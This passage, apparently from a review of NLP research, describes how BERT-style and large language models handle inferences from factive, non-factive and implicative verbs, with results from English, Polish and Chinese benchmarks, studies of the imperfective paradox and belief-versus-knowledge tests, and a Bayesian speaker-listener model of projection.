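| UW | 0.261 |
| MEANTIME | 0.181 |
| MegaVeridicality2 | 0.142 |
| FactBank | 0.073 |

On Ross and Pavlick's data, the regression predicts an error of about 0.29 for a sentence with the expected rating and about 1.22 for one whose rating is two points off. On MegaVeridicality2, the predicted errors are 0.36 and 0.65. The slope is shallower there because the expected rating is an average that ignores the frame, and BERT often predicted well where that average was wrong. This suggests that BERT had learned something about frames.

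It had not learned enough to handle "mislead". These are the human ratings and BERT's predictions for four sentences:

| Sentence | Human rating | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Someone misled a particular person to do a particular thing | 2.7 | −1.6 |
| A particular person was misled to do a particular thing | 2.7 | −1.21 |
| Someone was misled that a particular thing happened | −1.5 | −2.87 |
| Someone wasn't misled to do a particular thing | −0.3 | −0.6 |

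Being misled that something happened means believing something false, so the event probably did not happen. Being misled to do something means doing it for a bad reason, so the person did it. With ten answers coded as 3, 0 and −3, a mean of 2.7 means that nine raters said "yes" and one said "maybe". BERT's training data had no example of "mislead" with a true complement, and BERT predicted that the person did not do it. "Dupe", "deceive" and "fool" behave in the same way. The predictions for the infinitive are closer to zero than the one for the that-clause, so the frame had some influence, but far too little to reverse the sign.

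BERT correctly handled the affirmative sentences with "fake" and "misinform" that the recurrent networks got wrong in 2018. Jiang and de Marneffe attribute this to BERT memorising the verbs' usual ratings in the training data. Memorisation is also the simplest explanation for its failure on "mislead", where the usual rating gives the wrong answer.

In Ross and Pavlick's data, BERT's predictions for sentences with the same verb, frame and polarity varied much less than the human ratings, with an average variance of 0.19 against 0.64. For "I was convinced that ...", BERT predicted 1.13 when the complement was about an alarm, and people's mean rating was 1.5. It predicted 0.98 for "I was convinced that they would fetch up at the house in Soho", although that sentence continues "but it appears I was mistaken" and people rated it −2. Some of the extra variance in the human ratings is noise, because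 each is an average of only three answers, but BERT's prediction for the Soho sentence is clearly wrong.

Negated "think" and "believe" are another case where a useful habit goes wrong. Neg-raising sentences such as "I don't think that p" make up 58% of the CommitmentBank items under negation, and BERT got most of them right by predicting that p is false. Three exceptions show how it did so:

- One speaker says "I don't think it's been until recently that they had decided" something, which implies that they did decide it, recently. People rated it 1.25, and BERT predicted −1.99.
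- Another speaker asks whether someone is saying that they "don't think anything should be done in the short term". The question leaves the asker's own view open. People rated it 0, and BERT predicted −1.73.
- A third says, "I do not believe I am being unduly boastful", and goes on to say that very few of some items ever needed amendment. The clause about amendment is under "say", and "do not believe" does not negate it. People rated it 2.3, and BERT predicted −1.94.

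In the last case, BERT produced a strongly negative score because the words "do not believe" appeared nearby, even though they governed a different clause.

Two linguists classified the worst tenth of BERT's errors on each of the two sets of natural sentences. In the CommitmentBank, which includes the text before each sentence, 62% of the 55 errors came from missing what the context suggested about the complement. In Ross and Pavlick's data, which has almost no context, the largest group (35% of 250) were sentences whose rating followed the verb's signature while the training ratings for that verb were mixed. For instance, people rated "He did not see that Manning had glanced at him" 2, but "Jon did not see that they were hard pressed" −2. The first complement is a fact he missed, and the second is something Jon saw no evidence for. BERT predicted 0.47 and 1.45, ranking them in the wrong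 order. Another 13% of the errors in this dataset were probably mistakes in the human ratings, and BERT's prediction looked better than the rating.

### A check in Polish

Ziembicki, Wróblewska and Seweryn (2022, *Polish Natural Language Inference and Factivity*) tested HerBERT, a version of BERT trained on Polish. They used 2,432 sentences from a national corpus, each paired with its complement, covering 309 verbs followed by "że" (roughly "that"). Expert linguists labelled the pairs and marked each verb as factive or non-factive, so the test measures agreement with specialists rather than ordinary readers.

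HerBERT reached 88.6% accuracy and 88.5% F1 when given the whole sentence, and 90.2% accuracy and 89.5% F1 when given only the main verb. It can therefore get most of its score from the verb alone. A rule that labels factive verbs "entailment" and all others "neutral" is right on 85.5% of the pairs.

The remaining 352 pairs are the exceptions, such as a factive verb whose complement is not entailed. For example, the linguists labelled "How do you know he bought, Gosia?" neutral despite the factive verb. On the exceptions, HerBERT scored 62.9% with the whole sentence and 53.8% with the verb alone. With the whole sentence, it scored about 93% on typical pairs. The rest of the sentence seems to help with the exceptions, though the results varied by six to ten points across test portions.

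On the Polish data, as on the English, a pretrained model does well on typical uses of a verb and much worse on the others. The Polish data provide little evidence about signatures, because only about 5% of the sentences contain a negation of the relevant kind, contradictions make up 4.4% of the pairs, and there are no frames with an infinitive. The training and test portions also share verbs, and ten factive verbs account for 60% of all factive uses.

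### Learned interactions or memorised patterns

The in-domain correlation of 0.87 fits both explanations, because most test verbs also occurred in training. Tests that withhold verbs or frames from training are more informative. Gantt, Kane and White (2020), in *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects*, ran such a test on MegaVeridicality2 with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. They scored the model on a scale where 0 means always giving the most common answer in the dataset and 1 means giving the most common answer for each sentence.

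| Withheld from training | Rescaled accuracy |
|---|---|
| random sentences | 1.00 |
| all sentences with the test verbs | 0.92 |
| all sentences with the test frames | 0.83 |

RoBERTa scored only slightly lower on verbs for which it had seen no ratings, so memorised ratings cannot account for most of its score. This is the best evidence that pretraining gives the model some usable knowledge of verbs, though the study has no baseline with the verb masked. The drop was larger when the frame was new, even though the model had seen ratings for the same verbs in other frames, and "misled to do" is an extreme case of this.

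Ross and Pavlick's swaps also count against pure memorisation of ratings, because their BERT had no ratings to memorise. The swaps show that BERT responded differently to the same verb in different frames, but not that it drew the right conclusion in each.

Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021), in *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality*, tested whether BERT could use what it learned about verbs in a longer inference. They trained it separately on two kinds of sentence pair. In the first, the hypothesis was the complement of one of 30 verbs in the premise ("Someone realized that a boy was playing a guitar" entails "A boy was playing a guitar"). In the second, a plain sentence either entailed another sentence or did not ("A boy was playing a guitar" entails "A kid was playing a guitar"). They then tested BERT on pairs that combined the two steps, such as the premise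 "Someone realized that a boy was playing a guitar" with the hypothesis "A kid was playing a guitar".

| Verb supports its complement | Complement entails the hypothesis | BERT's accuracy (%) | People's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 100 | 98.8 |
| yes | no | 8.9 | 98.8 |
| no | yes | 100 | 44.9 |
| no | no | 100 | 99.6 |

BERT had learned both kinds of pair well, with accuracies of 99% and 89% on new examples. In the second row, it nearly always answered "entailment" because the verb was of the right type, ignoring the hypothesis. For example, given that someone remembered that a cat was playing with a device, it would accept that a boy was playing in the mud. Whenever a premise in its training pairs contained one of the 30 verbs, the verb alone determined the answer, so BERT could answer correctly without using anything else. In the third row, people often accepted the hypothesis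 after "believed", which is the usual veridicality bias, while BERT answered according to the verb's dictionary meaning.

Adding combined examples with only four of the verbs raised BERT's accuracy to 100%. The added examples also helped when Yanaka and colleagues removed the second kind of pair from training, so BERT was probably matching new items to familiar patterns rather than chaining two inferences.

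The results suggest that BERT registers verbs' frames and learned from text that verbs differ. Fine-tuning then taught it a typical answer for each verb, which it applied too widely. Its errors on verb-frame combinations left out of training show that it did not learn how verbs interact with frames in general.

### What later models changed

According to *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019), the large version of BERT beat the base version by 60.4 points on HANS items in which the sentence does not entail the clause embedded under its verb. The gap is larger than the differences between retrainings of the base model, so size probably mattered. By contrast, the score barely changed when Jiang and de Marneffe (2021) replaced BERT with RoBERTa, which was pretrained differently, and the two models' predictions had a correlation of 0.95.

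Scores on the recast CommitmentBank rose quickly. It became part of SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks meant to be hard for the models of its time. *SuperGLUE* (2019) reports that the best BERT baseline scored about 10 points below people on the CommitmentBank task. By early 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa averaged 90.3 across all the SuperGLUE tasks, above the human baseline of 89.8, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Because that average combines several unrelated tasks, it doesn't show how DeBERTa did on the passages that the five rules get wrong.

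The problem of combining inferences lasted longer. Fu and Frank (2023), in *SETI*, tested six pretrained models, including BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and T5, on the 30 verbs used by Yanaka and colleagues. RoBERTa and ALBERT almost solved the task of combining two inferences learned separately. In a harder version, all six models fell to about 50%. The training data for that version paired verbs like "realize" only with hypotheses that follow from the complement, and verbs like "hope" only with hypotheses that do not. The test reversed the pairing, so the right answer was always "not entailed". A model that used only the verb, or only the complement and the hypothesis, would fit the training data perfectly and get about half of the test wrong. Most of the models improved sharply after two examples of the missing combinations, though BERT needed more.

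## Asking large language models whether the embedded event happened

Fine-tuning taught BERT a typical answer for each verb, so its scores are weak evidence of what it had learned beforehand. A prompted large language model gets no labelled examples unless the experimenter includes them in the prompt. If it answers without examples that someone who "refused to leave" did not leave, it must have learned this in its general training. However, the experimenter has to explain the task in words, and a low score may mean only that the explanation failed.

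### Writing the prompt and reading the answer

A prompted model must work out what its labels mean from the wording of the question alone, whereas a fine-tuned classifier learns this from thousands of examples. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked models whether one text was true, false or neutral given another, and explained that "neutral" meant they couldn't tell. Meta's LLaMA 2 got 39% of ordinary NLI pairs right with this prompt and 61% with a slightly longer one that asked for the same judgement.

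A prompt can also include worked examples, which are test items with their correct answers. They show the model the format and how strict to be, for instance whether "didn't refuse to participate" is enough to conclude that the person participated. Examples that contain the verb under test also reveal its signature. Researchers call a prompt without examples zero-shot.

The experimenter can ask for a one-word answer or let the model write out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting). Many recent models reason by default, so researchers should state whether they switched this off.

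Finally, the experimenter can read either the model's reply or the probabilities it assigns to the possible answer words. Replies do not always contain a usable label. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, one small version of DeepSeek-R1 gave neither "yes" nor "no" to 61.5% of the questions. Probabilities always yield an answer, but a model may favour one word whatever the question. Zhao and others proposed a correction for this in 2021. It divides the probability of each label y by the probability the model gives that label when the item has no content:

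corrected score of y = P(y | test item) / P(y | empty item)

In an invented example, a model gives "true" 0.6, "neutral" 0.3 and "false" 0.1 on a test item, but 0.75, 0.15 and 0.1 on an empty one. Dividing the first scores by the second gives corrected scores of 0.8, 2 and 1, so the model's answer changes from "true" to "neutral".

### How the form of the question changes the score

The 2026 benchmark measured the effect of wording on 29 models. Its sentences contain "probably", "might" and "must" rather than clause-embedding verbs, but a test of verbs would ask the same kinds of question. One prompt states that Savir must be at the party and asks whether it is true that he will probably be there. Each question also has a negated version ("Is it false that ...?"), which changes the right answer from "yes" to "no". The models had to answer without reasoning first, or with as little reasoning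 as their settings allowed.

For each of the nine best models, accuracy differed by 19 to 50 percentage points between the best and worst of five question forms. The table gives the overall accuracy of four of them in per cent, with affirmative and negated versions combined.

| Model | Is it true (false) that ...? | Is it valid (invalid) to conclude that ...? | Does it (not) follow that ...? |
|---|---|---|---|
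| Gemma 4 31B | 85 | 100 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82 | 88 | 50 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 80 | 86 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 84 | 51 |

Almost all of the difference comes from the negated questions. Over all 29 models, accuracy on the five affirmative forms was between 67.6% and 71.4%. With negation, accuracy fell to 29.2% on "Does it not follow that ...?" and was between 48.8% and 58.4% on the other four forms. Accuracy also fell when "not correct" and "not valid" replaced "incorrect" and "invalid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy dropped from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%.

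A person who asks "Does it not follow that Savir will probably be there?" is usually inviting agreement. The models' "yes" may therefore reflect a normal reading of an ambiguous question, and the researchers acknowledge the ambiguity. Even so, a test of verbs that used this form would have made some of the best models look no better than chance. A tester should put the negation in the premise, where it is part of the verb's signature, and not in the question.

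The benchmark also shows why overall accuracy is not enough. The smallest Qwen 3 model scored 54.8% by answering "yes" to nearly everything. To expose this, the researchers calculated accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is "yes" and those whose right answer is "no", and reported the lower figure. A model that always gives the same answer gets 0, and random guessing gets 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models were above 0.5, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675. A test of signatures can also use the lowest accuracy among its three labels.

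### English factive and non-factive verbs in 2023

Basmov and colleagues tested OpenAI's models of the time and LLaMA 2 on inferences that people find trivial. They started with pairs of simple sentences of three types:

- Replacing a noun phrase with a pronoun. "Fred broke the window" entails "Someone broke the window".
- Replacing a term with a broader or narrower one. Someone who planted blue and purple pansies planted pansies, but someone who made a dress did not necessarily make a long dress.
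- Removing an adverb of uncertainty. People who were "allegedly inhabiting the home" may not have been inhabiting it.

They then put each premise under 23 presupposition triggers, mostly factive verbs and expressions such as "realize" and "be glad", which should not change the answer. They also put the pronoun pairs and the broader or narrower pairs under 23 non-factives such as "hope" and "believe", which should always make the answer "neutral". For a human comparison, three people labelled 100 items of each kind, and the majority answer counted.

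The table gives accuracy in per cent. GPT-3.5 is text-davinci-003, and ChatGPT is the version from March 2023.

| Premise and change | Right answer | People | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 | LLaMA 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, pronoun | entailment | 100 | 39 | 53 | 84 | 100 | 31 |
| Alone, term, follows | entailment | 89 | 25 | 43 | 39 | 70 | 36 |
| Alone, term, does not follow | neutral | 94 | 28 | 42 | 88 | 56 | 35 |
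| Alone, adverb removed | neutral | 100 | 5 | 9 | 70 | 38 | 9 |
| Under trigger, pronoun | entailment | 100 | 65 | 72 | 90 | 100 | 32 |
| Under trigger, term, follows | entailment | 97 | 38 | 56 | 39 | 71 | 37 |
| Under trigger, term, does not follow | neutral | 95 | 19 | 29 | 87 | 53 | 39 |
| Under trigger, adverb removed | neutral | 99 | 3 | 8 | 63 | 30 | 29 |
| Under non-factive, pronoun | neutral | 100 | 41 | 40 | 45 | 3 | 65 |
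| Under non-factive, term, follows without it | neutral | 99 | 27 | 30 | 84 | 56 | 52 |
| Under non-factive, term, does not follow | neutral | 100 | 17 | 22 | 94 | 69 | 42 |

The June version of GPT-4 identified every pronoun entailment, alone or under a trigger, but it also answered "entailment" in 97% of cases when the premise began with a non-factive such as "I hope". GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" to 39% of the pronoun pairs alone, 65% under triggers and 51% under non-factives, so it apparently treated any embedding as a sign that the clause was true. LLaMA 2 looks better on non-factives, where "neutral" is the right answer, but it answered "neutral" about as often without them (61% against 65% on pronoun pairs).

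Asking ChatGPT to think step by step made it answer "neutral" almost always on the pronoun pairs:

| Pronoun pairs | Right answer | One-word answer, accuracy | Step by step, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| alone | entailment | 53% | 7% |
| under triggers | entailment | 72% | 8% |
| under non-factives | neutral | 40% | 99% |

A study that tested only non-factive verbs would have reported a large improvement. Basmov and colleagues read 55 of the reasoning texts and found that some mentioned the embedding verb but none used it to decide the answer. A common mistake was to treat "someone" as a particular other person and conclude that "Mary lent him money" did not entail "Someone lent him money". Rewording the prompt had a smaller effect, but accuracy on the pronoun pairs under non-factives varied from 20% to 41% across three equivalent versions.

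Each hypothesis differs from the embedded clause, so a wrong answer can come from the pronoun or the broader term rather than the verb. Comparing the results with those for the same pair standing alone helps to separate these causes. Basmov and colleagues left out implicative verbs such as "manage to" and did not negate the non-factives, so the results show only part of how the models handled signatures.

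Basmov's annotators were also surprisingly strict. They almost never treated the complement of a neutral verb as true, whereas Ross and Pavlick's raters often did. The five annotators, who had proved reliable in earlier tasks, chose among three labels, including "can't tell". Their instructions probably led them to judge what the sentence strictly establishes, and the models failed by that standard.

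### The Chinese Factivity Inference Evaluation

Two years later, the best systems in a Chinese competition came close to expert labels. *Overview of CCL25-Eval Task 4* (Cong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how 74 teams tried to get language models to judge whether an embedded clause is true, false or uncertain. For example, "Xiaozhou zhidao Xiaobo lai le" (Xiaozhou knows that Xiaobo came) implies that the clause "Xiaobo came" is true. Replacing "zhidao" (know) with "huangcheng" (falsely claim) implies that it is false, and replacing it with "xiangxin" (believe) leaves it uncertain.

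The dataset has 2,988 items. A doctoral student wrote 845 of them as simple sentences without context, and 2,143 come from a large corpus of Chinese text. Three doctoral students who specialise in factivity labelled each item independently, discussed their disagreements and took the majority label. The organisers did not score 38 items with verbs meaning "pretend", because linguists disagree about whether someone who pretends to perform an action performs it.

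Teams received a sample set of 1,000 labelled items a month in advance, then had a week to label the other 1,988 during the competition. The organisers say they withheld a random half of the predicates from the sample set to test whether systems could handle new ones. The test was weaker than that, because by their own counts the sample set contains 70 of the dataset's 82 predicates, so only 12 of the 78 in the test set were entirely new. Many more were new only in the corpus sentences, which cover 19 predicates in the sample set and 70 in the test set.

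As a baseline, the organisers used Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, both before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table compares the model's percentage accuracy with that of the best entries.

| System | Constructed sentences | Corpus sentences | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
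| Qwen2 7B, prompted only | 53.7 | 69.9 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2 7B, fine-tuned | 94.7 | 88.9 | 90.7 |
| Best fine-tuned entry | 97.8 | 92.5 | 94.0 |
| Best prompted entry | 97.8 | 92.6 | 94.0 |

The best prompted entry beat the best fine-tuned entry by a single item out of 1,988. A small model needed fine-tuning to reach 90%, but a strong model reached it with a good prompt alone. The organisers' overall averages for the baseline weight the constructed sentences at 30%, their share of the sample set, although these sentences make up 27% of the test set. The discrepancy changes the averages by less than half a point, but it leaves unclear which items the baseline had to label.

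The model without fine-tuning did worse on the constructed sentences than on the corpus sentences, while nearly all the competition entries did better on the constructed ones. Negation may explain this, since Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *System Report for CCL25-Eval Task 4*, observed that the constructed sentences negate the predicate more often. A model that ignores negation loses points on these sentences. A model with a rule for each verb can apply it directly to them because they contain little else, whereas in corpus sentences the surrounding text can override the rule.

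The expert labels reflect the judgements of three linguists, not those of ordinary readers, and the organisers report no score for untrained people. Teams could also submit twice a day and see their results immediately, which let them adjust their systems to the test set.

### What rules and examples do to the claim

The best prompted entry used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. The team had the model analyse the labelled sample items and write rules for each type of predicate, then put these rules into the prompt as reasoning steps. The entry was in the track without fine-tuning, but it still learned from labelled data through the rules in its prompt.

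Zhang and colleagues recorded how their score rose as they added information, which shows roughly how much the prompt contributed. Every prompt in the first three rows already defined the classes of predicate and gave examples. The first three scores are for the 700 corpus sentences in the sample set, and the last is for the full test set.

| What the prompt adds | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
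| Nothing: the model has to classify the predicate itself | DeepSeek-V3 | 72.1% |
| The class of the predicate in the item | DeepSeek-V3 | 85.3% |
| The class of the predicate in the item | DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 87.8% |
| Finer classes, rules for difficult verbs and a note on negated hypotheses | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% |

Naming the verb's class in the prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 13 points, but this in effect gave the model the verb's signature, which it then only had to apply. The 72.1% accuracy without the class name is a better estimate of what DeepSeek-V3 could do with its own knowledge of the verbs, although some of its errors may be reasonable disagreements with the linguists' classification.

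Some of the later rules fit the dataset more than the language. Zhang and colleagues treated the verb for "criticise" as non-factive in corpus sentences but as factive for certain complements in constructed ones, because the two kinds of sentence tended to contain different complements. Under one rule for "ganjue" (feel), the answer is always "uncertain" if the embedded clause is about someone other than the person who feels. They also chose and refined some of the rules using official scores on the test set. A high score with such a prompt is weak evidence that the model would handle "feel" correctly in other text.

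Not every rule undermines the claim, however. The linguists had to decide how to label doubtful cases, such as whether "did not prove that" leaves the clause uncertain, and a model cannot guess that decision. An example with a different verb can teach the convention without revealing the signature of the verb under test. To claim that a model knows the pattern, a tester should therefore report a prompt that explains the labels but names no verb from the test set. If the prompt does contain rules, three further checks help:

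- Score the verbs that no rule or example mentions separately. The 12 new predicates in the Chinese test set could have served for this, but the published scores do not separate them.
- Apply the rules without the model, by looking up each verb's class and reading off the answer. If this does as well, the model added nothing.
- State a false class for a familiar verb, for example that "know" is non-factive. If the model's answers change accordingly, it is following the prompt and not its own knowledge.

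Basmov and colleagues gave the models no examples because every group in their data has the same pattern, which a model could copy. Cong and colleagues expect future models to reach the level of experts without examples or elaborate prompts. This is plausible given how strong models have become, but the competition did not test it.

### "Was building" and "built"

An inference can depend on the verb and its grammar even without an embedded clause. "The boy was running" entails that he ran, but "The carpenter was building a gazebo" does not entail that he built one. Linguists call this the imperfective paradox. "Build a gazebo" is telic, meaning the event has a built-in endpoint, and the progressive "was building" does not indicate whether the carpenter reached it. "Run" is atelic, so any stretch of running counts as having run.

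Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, wrote sentences for 100 telic and 100 atelic verbs, each with and without an interruption, for a total of 400 items. They used Gemini to help write the sentences, and three native speakers checked the wording.

| Group | Premise | Hypothesis | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The carpenter was building a gazebo, but a storm destroyed the frame | He built a gazebo | false |
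| B | The athletes were running on the track, but it started to hail | They ran on the track | true |
| C | The carpenter was building a gazebo | He built a gazebo | unknown |
| D | The athletes were running on the track | They ran on the track | true |

They ran seven open models with seven to nine billion parameters, using four prompts. The basic prompt told the model to be a strict logician and to make no common-sense assumptions. The others added a definition of the two kinds of verb, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or told the model to imagine, before answering, three ways the event could have been interrupted.

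To measure whether a model distinguishes the two kinds of verb, they subtracted the share of "true" answers in group C from the accuracy in group D. A model that always answers "true" gets 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always answers "unknown" gets 0 − 0 = 0. With the basic prompt, Qwen2.5 7B got 0.97 − 0.53 = 0.44. These are the averages over the seven models:

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
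| Basic | 23% | 93% | 9% | 99% | 0.08 |
| With definition | 34% | 95% | 35% | 94% | 0.32 |
| Step by step | 24% | 77% | 67% | 60% | 0.27 |
| Imagined interruptions | 18% | 43% | 80% | 22% | 0.03 |

With the basic prompt, the models nearly always concluded that the gazebo got built, and they still did so about half the time when the premise mentioned the storm. Imagining interruptions had the opposite effect. Llama 3.1 8B then got every group D item wrong, no longer accepting even that athletes who were running had run. Ma and Miyao call reasoning a trade-off because it improved accuracy on "build" but reduced it on "run". However, their gap measure rose with step-by-step reasoning for all seven models except Qwen2.5. Reasoning made the models more cautious overall, but it also helped most of them distinguish the two kinds of verb.

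Ma and Miyao also compared four classes of telic verb, using the basic prompt. In group A, the models were right on 46% of the items with verbs of motion to a goal, such as "cross", but on only 21% with verbs of changing state, such as "melt", and 18% with verbs of creation, such as "build". In group C, accuracy was about 7 points higher for motion verbs than for creation verbs. Ma and Miyao suggest that mentioning the making of an object leads a model to predict that the object was finished. The difference was statistically reliable across models, but the dataset has only 8 motion verbs, against 44 verbs of changing state and 39 of creation. Each motion verb accounts for 12.5 points of a model's score for that class, so other motion verbs could give a different result.

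They further argue that the models represent the difference between "was building" and "built" but do not use it when answering. The evidence is weak. It comes from the word vectors of BERT, which was not one of the seven models, and from a correlation over the four verb classes (p = 0.07).

The failure was much smaller in larger models. Of five sizes of Qwen2.5, the smallest (1.5 billion parameters) had a gap of 0, while the 32- and 72-billion models reached 0.83 and 0.81. The 32-billion model was right on 91% of group C. The answers counted as correct come from linguistic theory. The native speakers judged grammar, fluency and adequacy, and Ma and Miyao acknowledge that ordinary readers may judge some items differently. For example, someone who hears that a carpenter was building a gazebo last year may well assume it is finished.

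### Believing something false

A verb such as "believe" also separates whether the complement is true from whether the person believes it. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues tested whether models make this distinction by putting 13,000 questions to 24 of them in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). In one task, the user states a belief ("I believe that ...") and then asks whether they believe it. The right answer is always "yes", even if the belief is false.

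GPT-4o answered correctly for 98.2% of the true beliefs but only 64.4% of the false ones, and DeepSeek R1 dropped from over 90% to 14.4%. The researchers also concluded that most models do not reliably treat knowledge as requiring truth, the basic property of a factive verb.

The models' errors depended on who held the belief. According to Nature Asia's summary of the article (2025), models released since GPT-4o were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user stated it as "I believe that ...". With "Mary believes that ...", their accuracy fell by only 1.6%. The verb and the frame are the same, so these models can evidently interpret "believe". When the user held the false belief, the models tended to correct it instead of answering the question.

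*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* tested this explanation in August 2026 with the same 1,000 statements, ten open models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. The gap between accuracy on true and false statements was 28 points for "believe" but varied widely across the expressions.

| Expression | Accuracy on true minus accuracy on false statements |
|---|---|
| I vaguely remember that | +50 points |
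| I am certain that | +49 points |
| I believe that | +28 points |
| I seriously doubt that | −14 points |

The negative figure fits the same explanation, because doubting a true statement is a mistake and the models were less willing to confirm that the user doubted one. The five largest models usually scored above 90% when the user's stated confidence was between 0% and 80%, but their accuracy on false statements fell by 18 to 48 points when it was 100%.

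The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt that required, allowed or forbade checking the facts. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", average accuracy on false statements was 48.3% without this sentence. It fell to 37.2% when fact-checking was required, and rose to 56.8% when it was allowed and 80.7% when it was forbidden. Most of the errors therefore came from models judging whether the statement was true instead of answering the question asked. However, "yes" is always the right answer in this task, so an instruction that merely made models more agreeable would also raise the score.

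A second experiment guards against the possibility that a model simply tends to say "yes". The researchers reduced the influence of the claim's words on the model's computation while it produced its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at judging whether the same false claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. A general tendency to say "yes" would have lowered the second score much more. The method worked clearly in only one of the ten models.

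People also draw conclusions when a speaker chooses a verb like "think". *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which covers 41 open models, reports that both people and models more readily attribute a false belief to John after "John thinks ..." than after a description of where he looks. A model that treats "think" as a hint that the complement is false may therefore be reproducing a human habit.

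### Which models the evidence covers

None of these tests includes a model released in the second half of 2026.

| Test | Most recent or strongest models |
|---|---|
| English factive and non-factive verbs | GPT-4 (June 2023), LLaMA 2 70B |
| Chinese predicates | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-R1 |
| "Was building" and "built" | Qwen2.5 72B |
| First-person beliefs | GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in 2025; Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 in 2026 |
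| Question forms, with "probably" and "must" | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemma 4 |

The results for English factive and non-factive verbs are the oldest and probably the least informative about current models. In Ma and Miyao's study, a larger version of the same model removed most of the error, and the best Chinese entries agreed with the experts on 94% of items, though their prompts helped a great deal. The sensitivity to question form appeared in more recent models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4. But those models had to answer with little or no reasoning, and the worst scores came from questions that a person might also misread.

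## Comparing the graded judgements of models and people

Most tests of prompted models mark each answer right or wrong against a label. A model can match the label most people would choose and still fail to reproduce how their ratings change with the verb, the rest of the sentence and what the reader already believes.

Projection inferences come in degrees. If Paul asks "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?", he seems to believe that Julian does. If he asks "Does John think that Julian dances salsa?", his question is much weaker evidence of that belief. A hearer will also more readily suppose that Julian dances salsa after learning that he is Cuban than after learning that he is German. In this invented example, people and two models rate from 0 to 1 how certain Paul is that Julian dances salsa.

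| Paul's verb | Julian is | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| know | Cuban | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| know | German | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| think | Cuban | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| think | German | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If ratings above 0.5 count as "yes", Model A's answers match people's in all four rows and Model B's match in three. But Model A's ratings don't change with where Julian comes from, while people's change by 0.20 to 0.25. Model B's ratings are all 0.15 lower than people's, so they reproduce every difference between the rows.

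### Verbs and background facts

Degen and Tonhauser (2021), in *Prior Beliefs Modulate Projection*, measured both effects in people. Grove and White later reanalysed the ratings from this experiment, which used background facts such as the one about Sophia's tattoo. It combined 20 clauses with 20 verbs. Participants rated the speaker's certainty and, in a separate block, how likely each clause was given the fact. The more favourable fact raised the certainty ratings by 0.14 on average, and the order of the verbs was almost the same as in an earlier experiment without such facts.

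A participant's own belief about a clause predicted their certainty ratings better than the group's average belief did. Some of the disagreement among participants therefore comes from different beliefs about Julian rather than different readings of the verb.

Pan and Bergen (2025), in *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*, gave the same clauses, facts and verbs to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. They first asked how likely each clause was given the fact, then whether the speaker was certain that the clause was true. The models answered both questions with a number from 0 to 1, so they did the same task as the human raters.

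The models had the relevant background knowledge. The favourable fact raised their estimates of how likely the clause was to be true by 0.53 to 0.56, compared with 0.45 for people. The models' certainty ratings rose by 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.08 for GPT-4 and 0.20 for GPT-4o.

These averages are close to the human 0.14, but the pattern across verbs was different. After an unfavourable fact, GPT-4o's certainty ratings averaged only 0.06 and GPT-3.5-turbo's 0.13, and both models rated most verbs nearly alike, apart from clear factives such as "know" and "be annoyed". GPT-4 ranked the verbs roughly as people do but responded little to the facts. None of the three models combined information from the verb and the fact as people did.

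### A Bayesian model of speaker and listener

Pan and Bergen asked whether a program needs an explicit representation of the speaker's beliefs to predict these ratings. They compared the GPT models with a Rational Speech Act model from Pan (2023), *Projection inferences with clause-embedding predicates in RSA models*. In this framework, a listener works out what a speaker believes by considering why she chose these words over others.

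It covers the question "Does Julian dance salsa?" and four others, which ask whether John knows or thinks that Julian does, or that he does not. Let b be the speaker's degree of belief that Julian dances salsa, from 0 to 1. The computation has three steps.

1. A literal listener assigns each question u a threshold θ and treats every belief above it as equally likely. So L₀(b | u) = 1/(1 − θ) if b > θ, and 0 otherwise.
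2. A speaker prefers questions that would lead this listener to her actual belief, but avoids costly ones. S(u | b) is proportional to exp(α[ln L₀(b | u) − C(u)]). The cost C rises with an embedded clause and with "not", and α sets how strictly she picks the best question.
3. A pragmatic listener combines what the choice of question reveals with what he believed beforehand. L(b | u) is proportional to q × S(u | b) + (1 − q) × P(b), where P(b) is his prior belief and q is the probability that the question is really about John's state of mind.

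The weight q depends on the verb. If Paul wants to know whether John is informed, he probably takes it for granted that Julian dances salsa, and his choice of verb is revealing. If Paul is using John as a source to find out whether Julian dances, the listener has to rely on their own prior.

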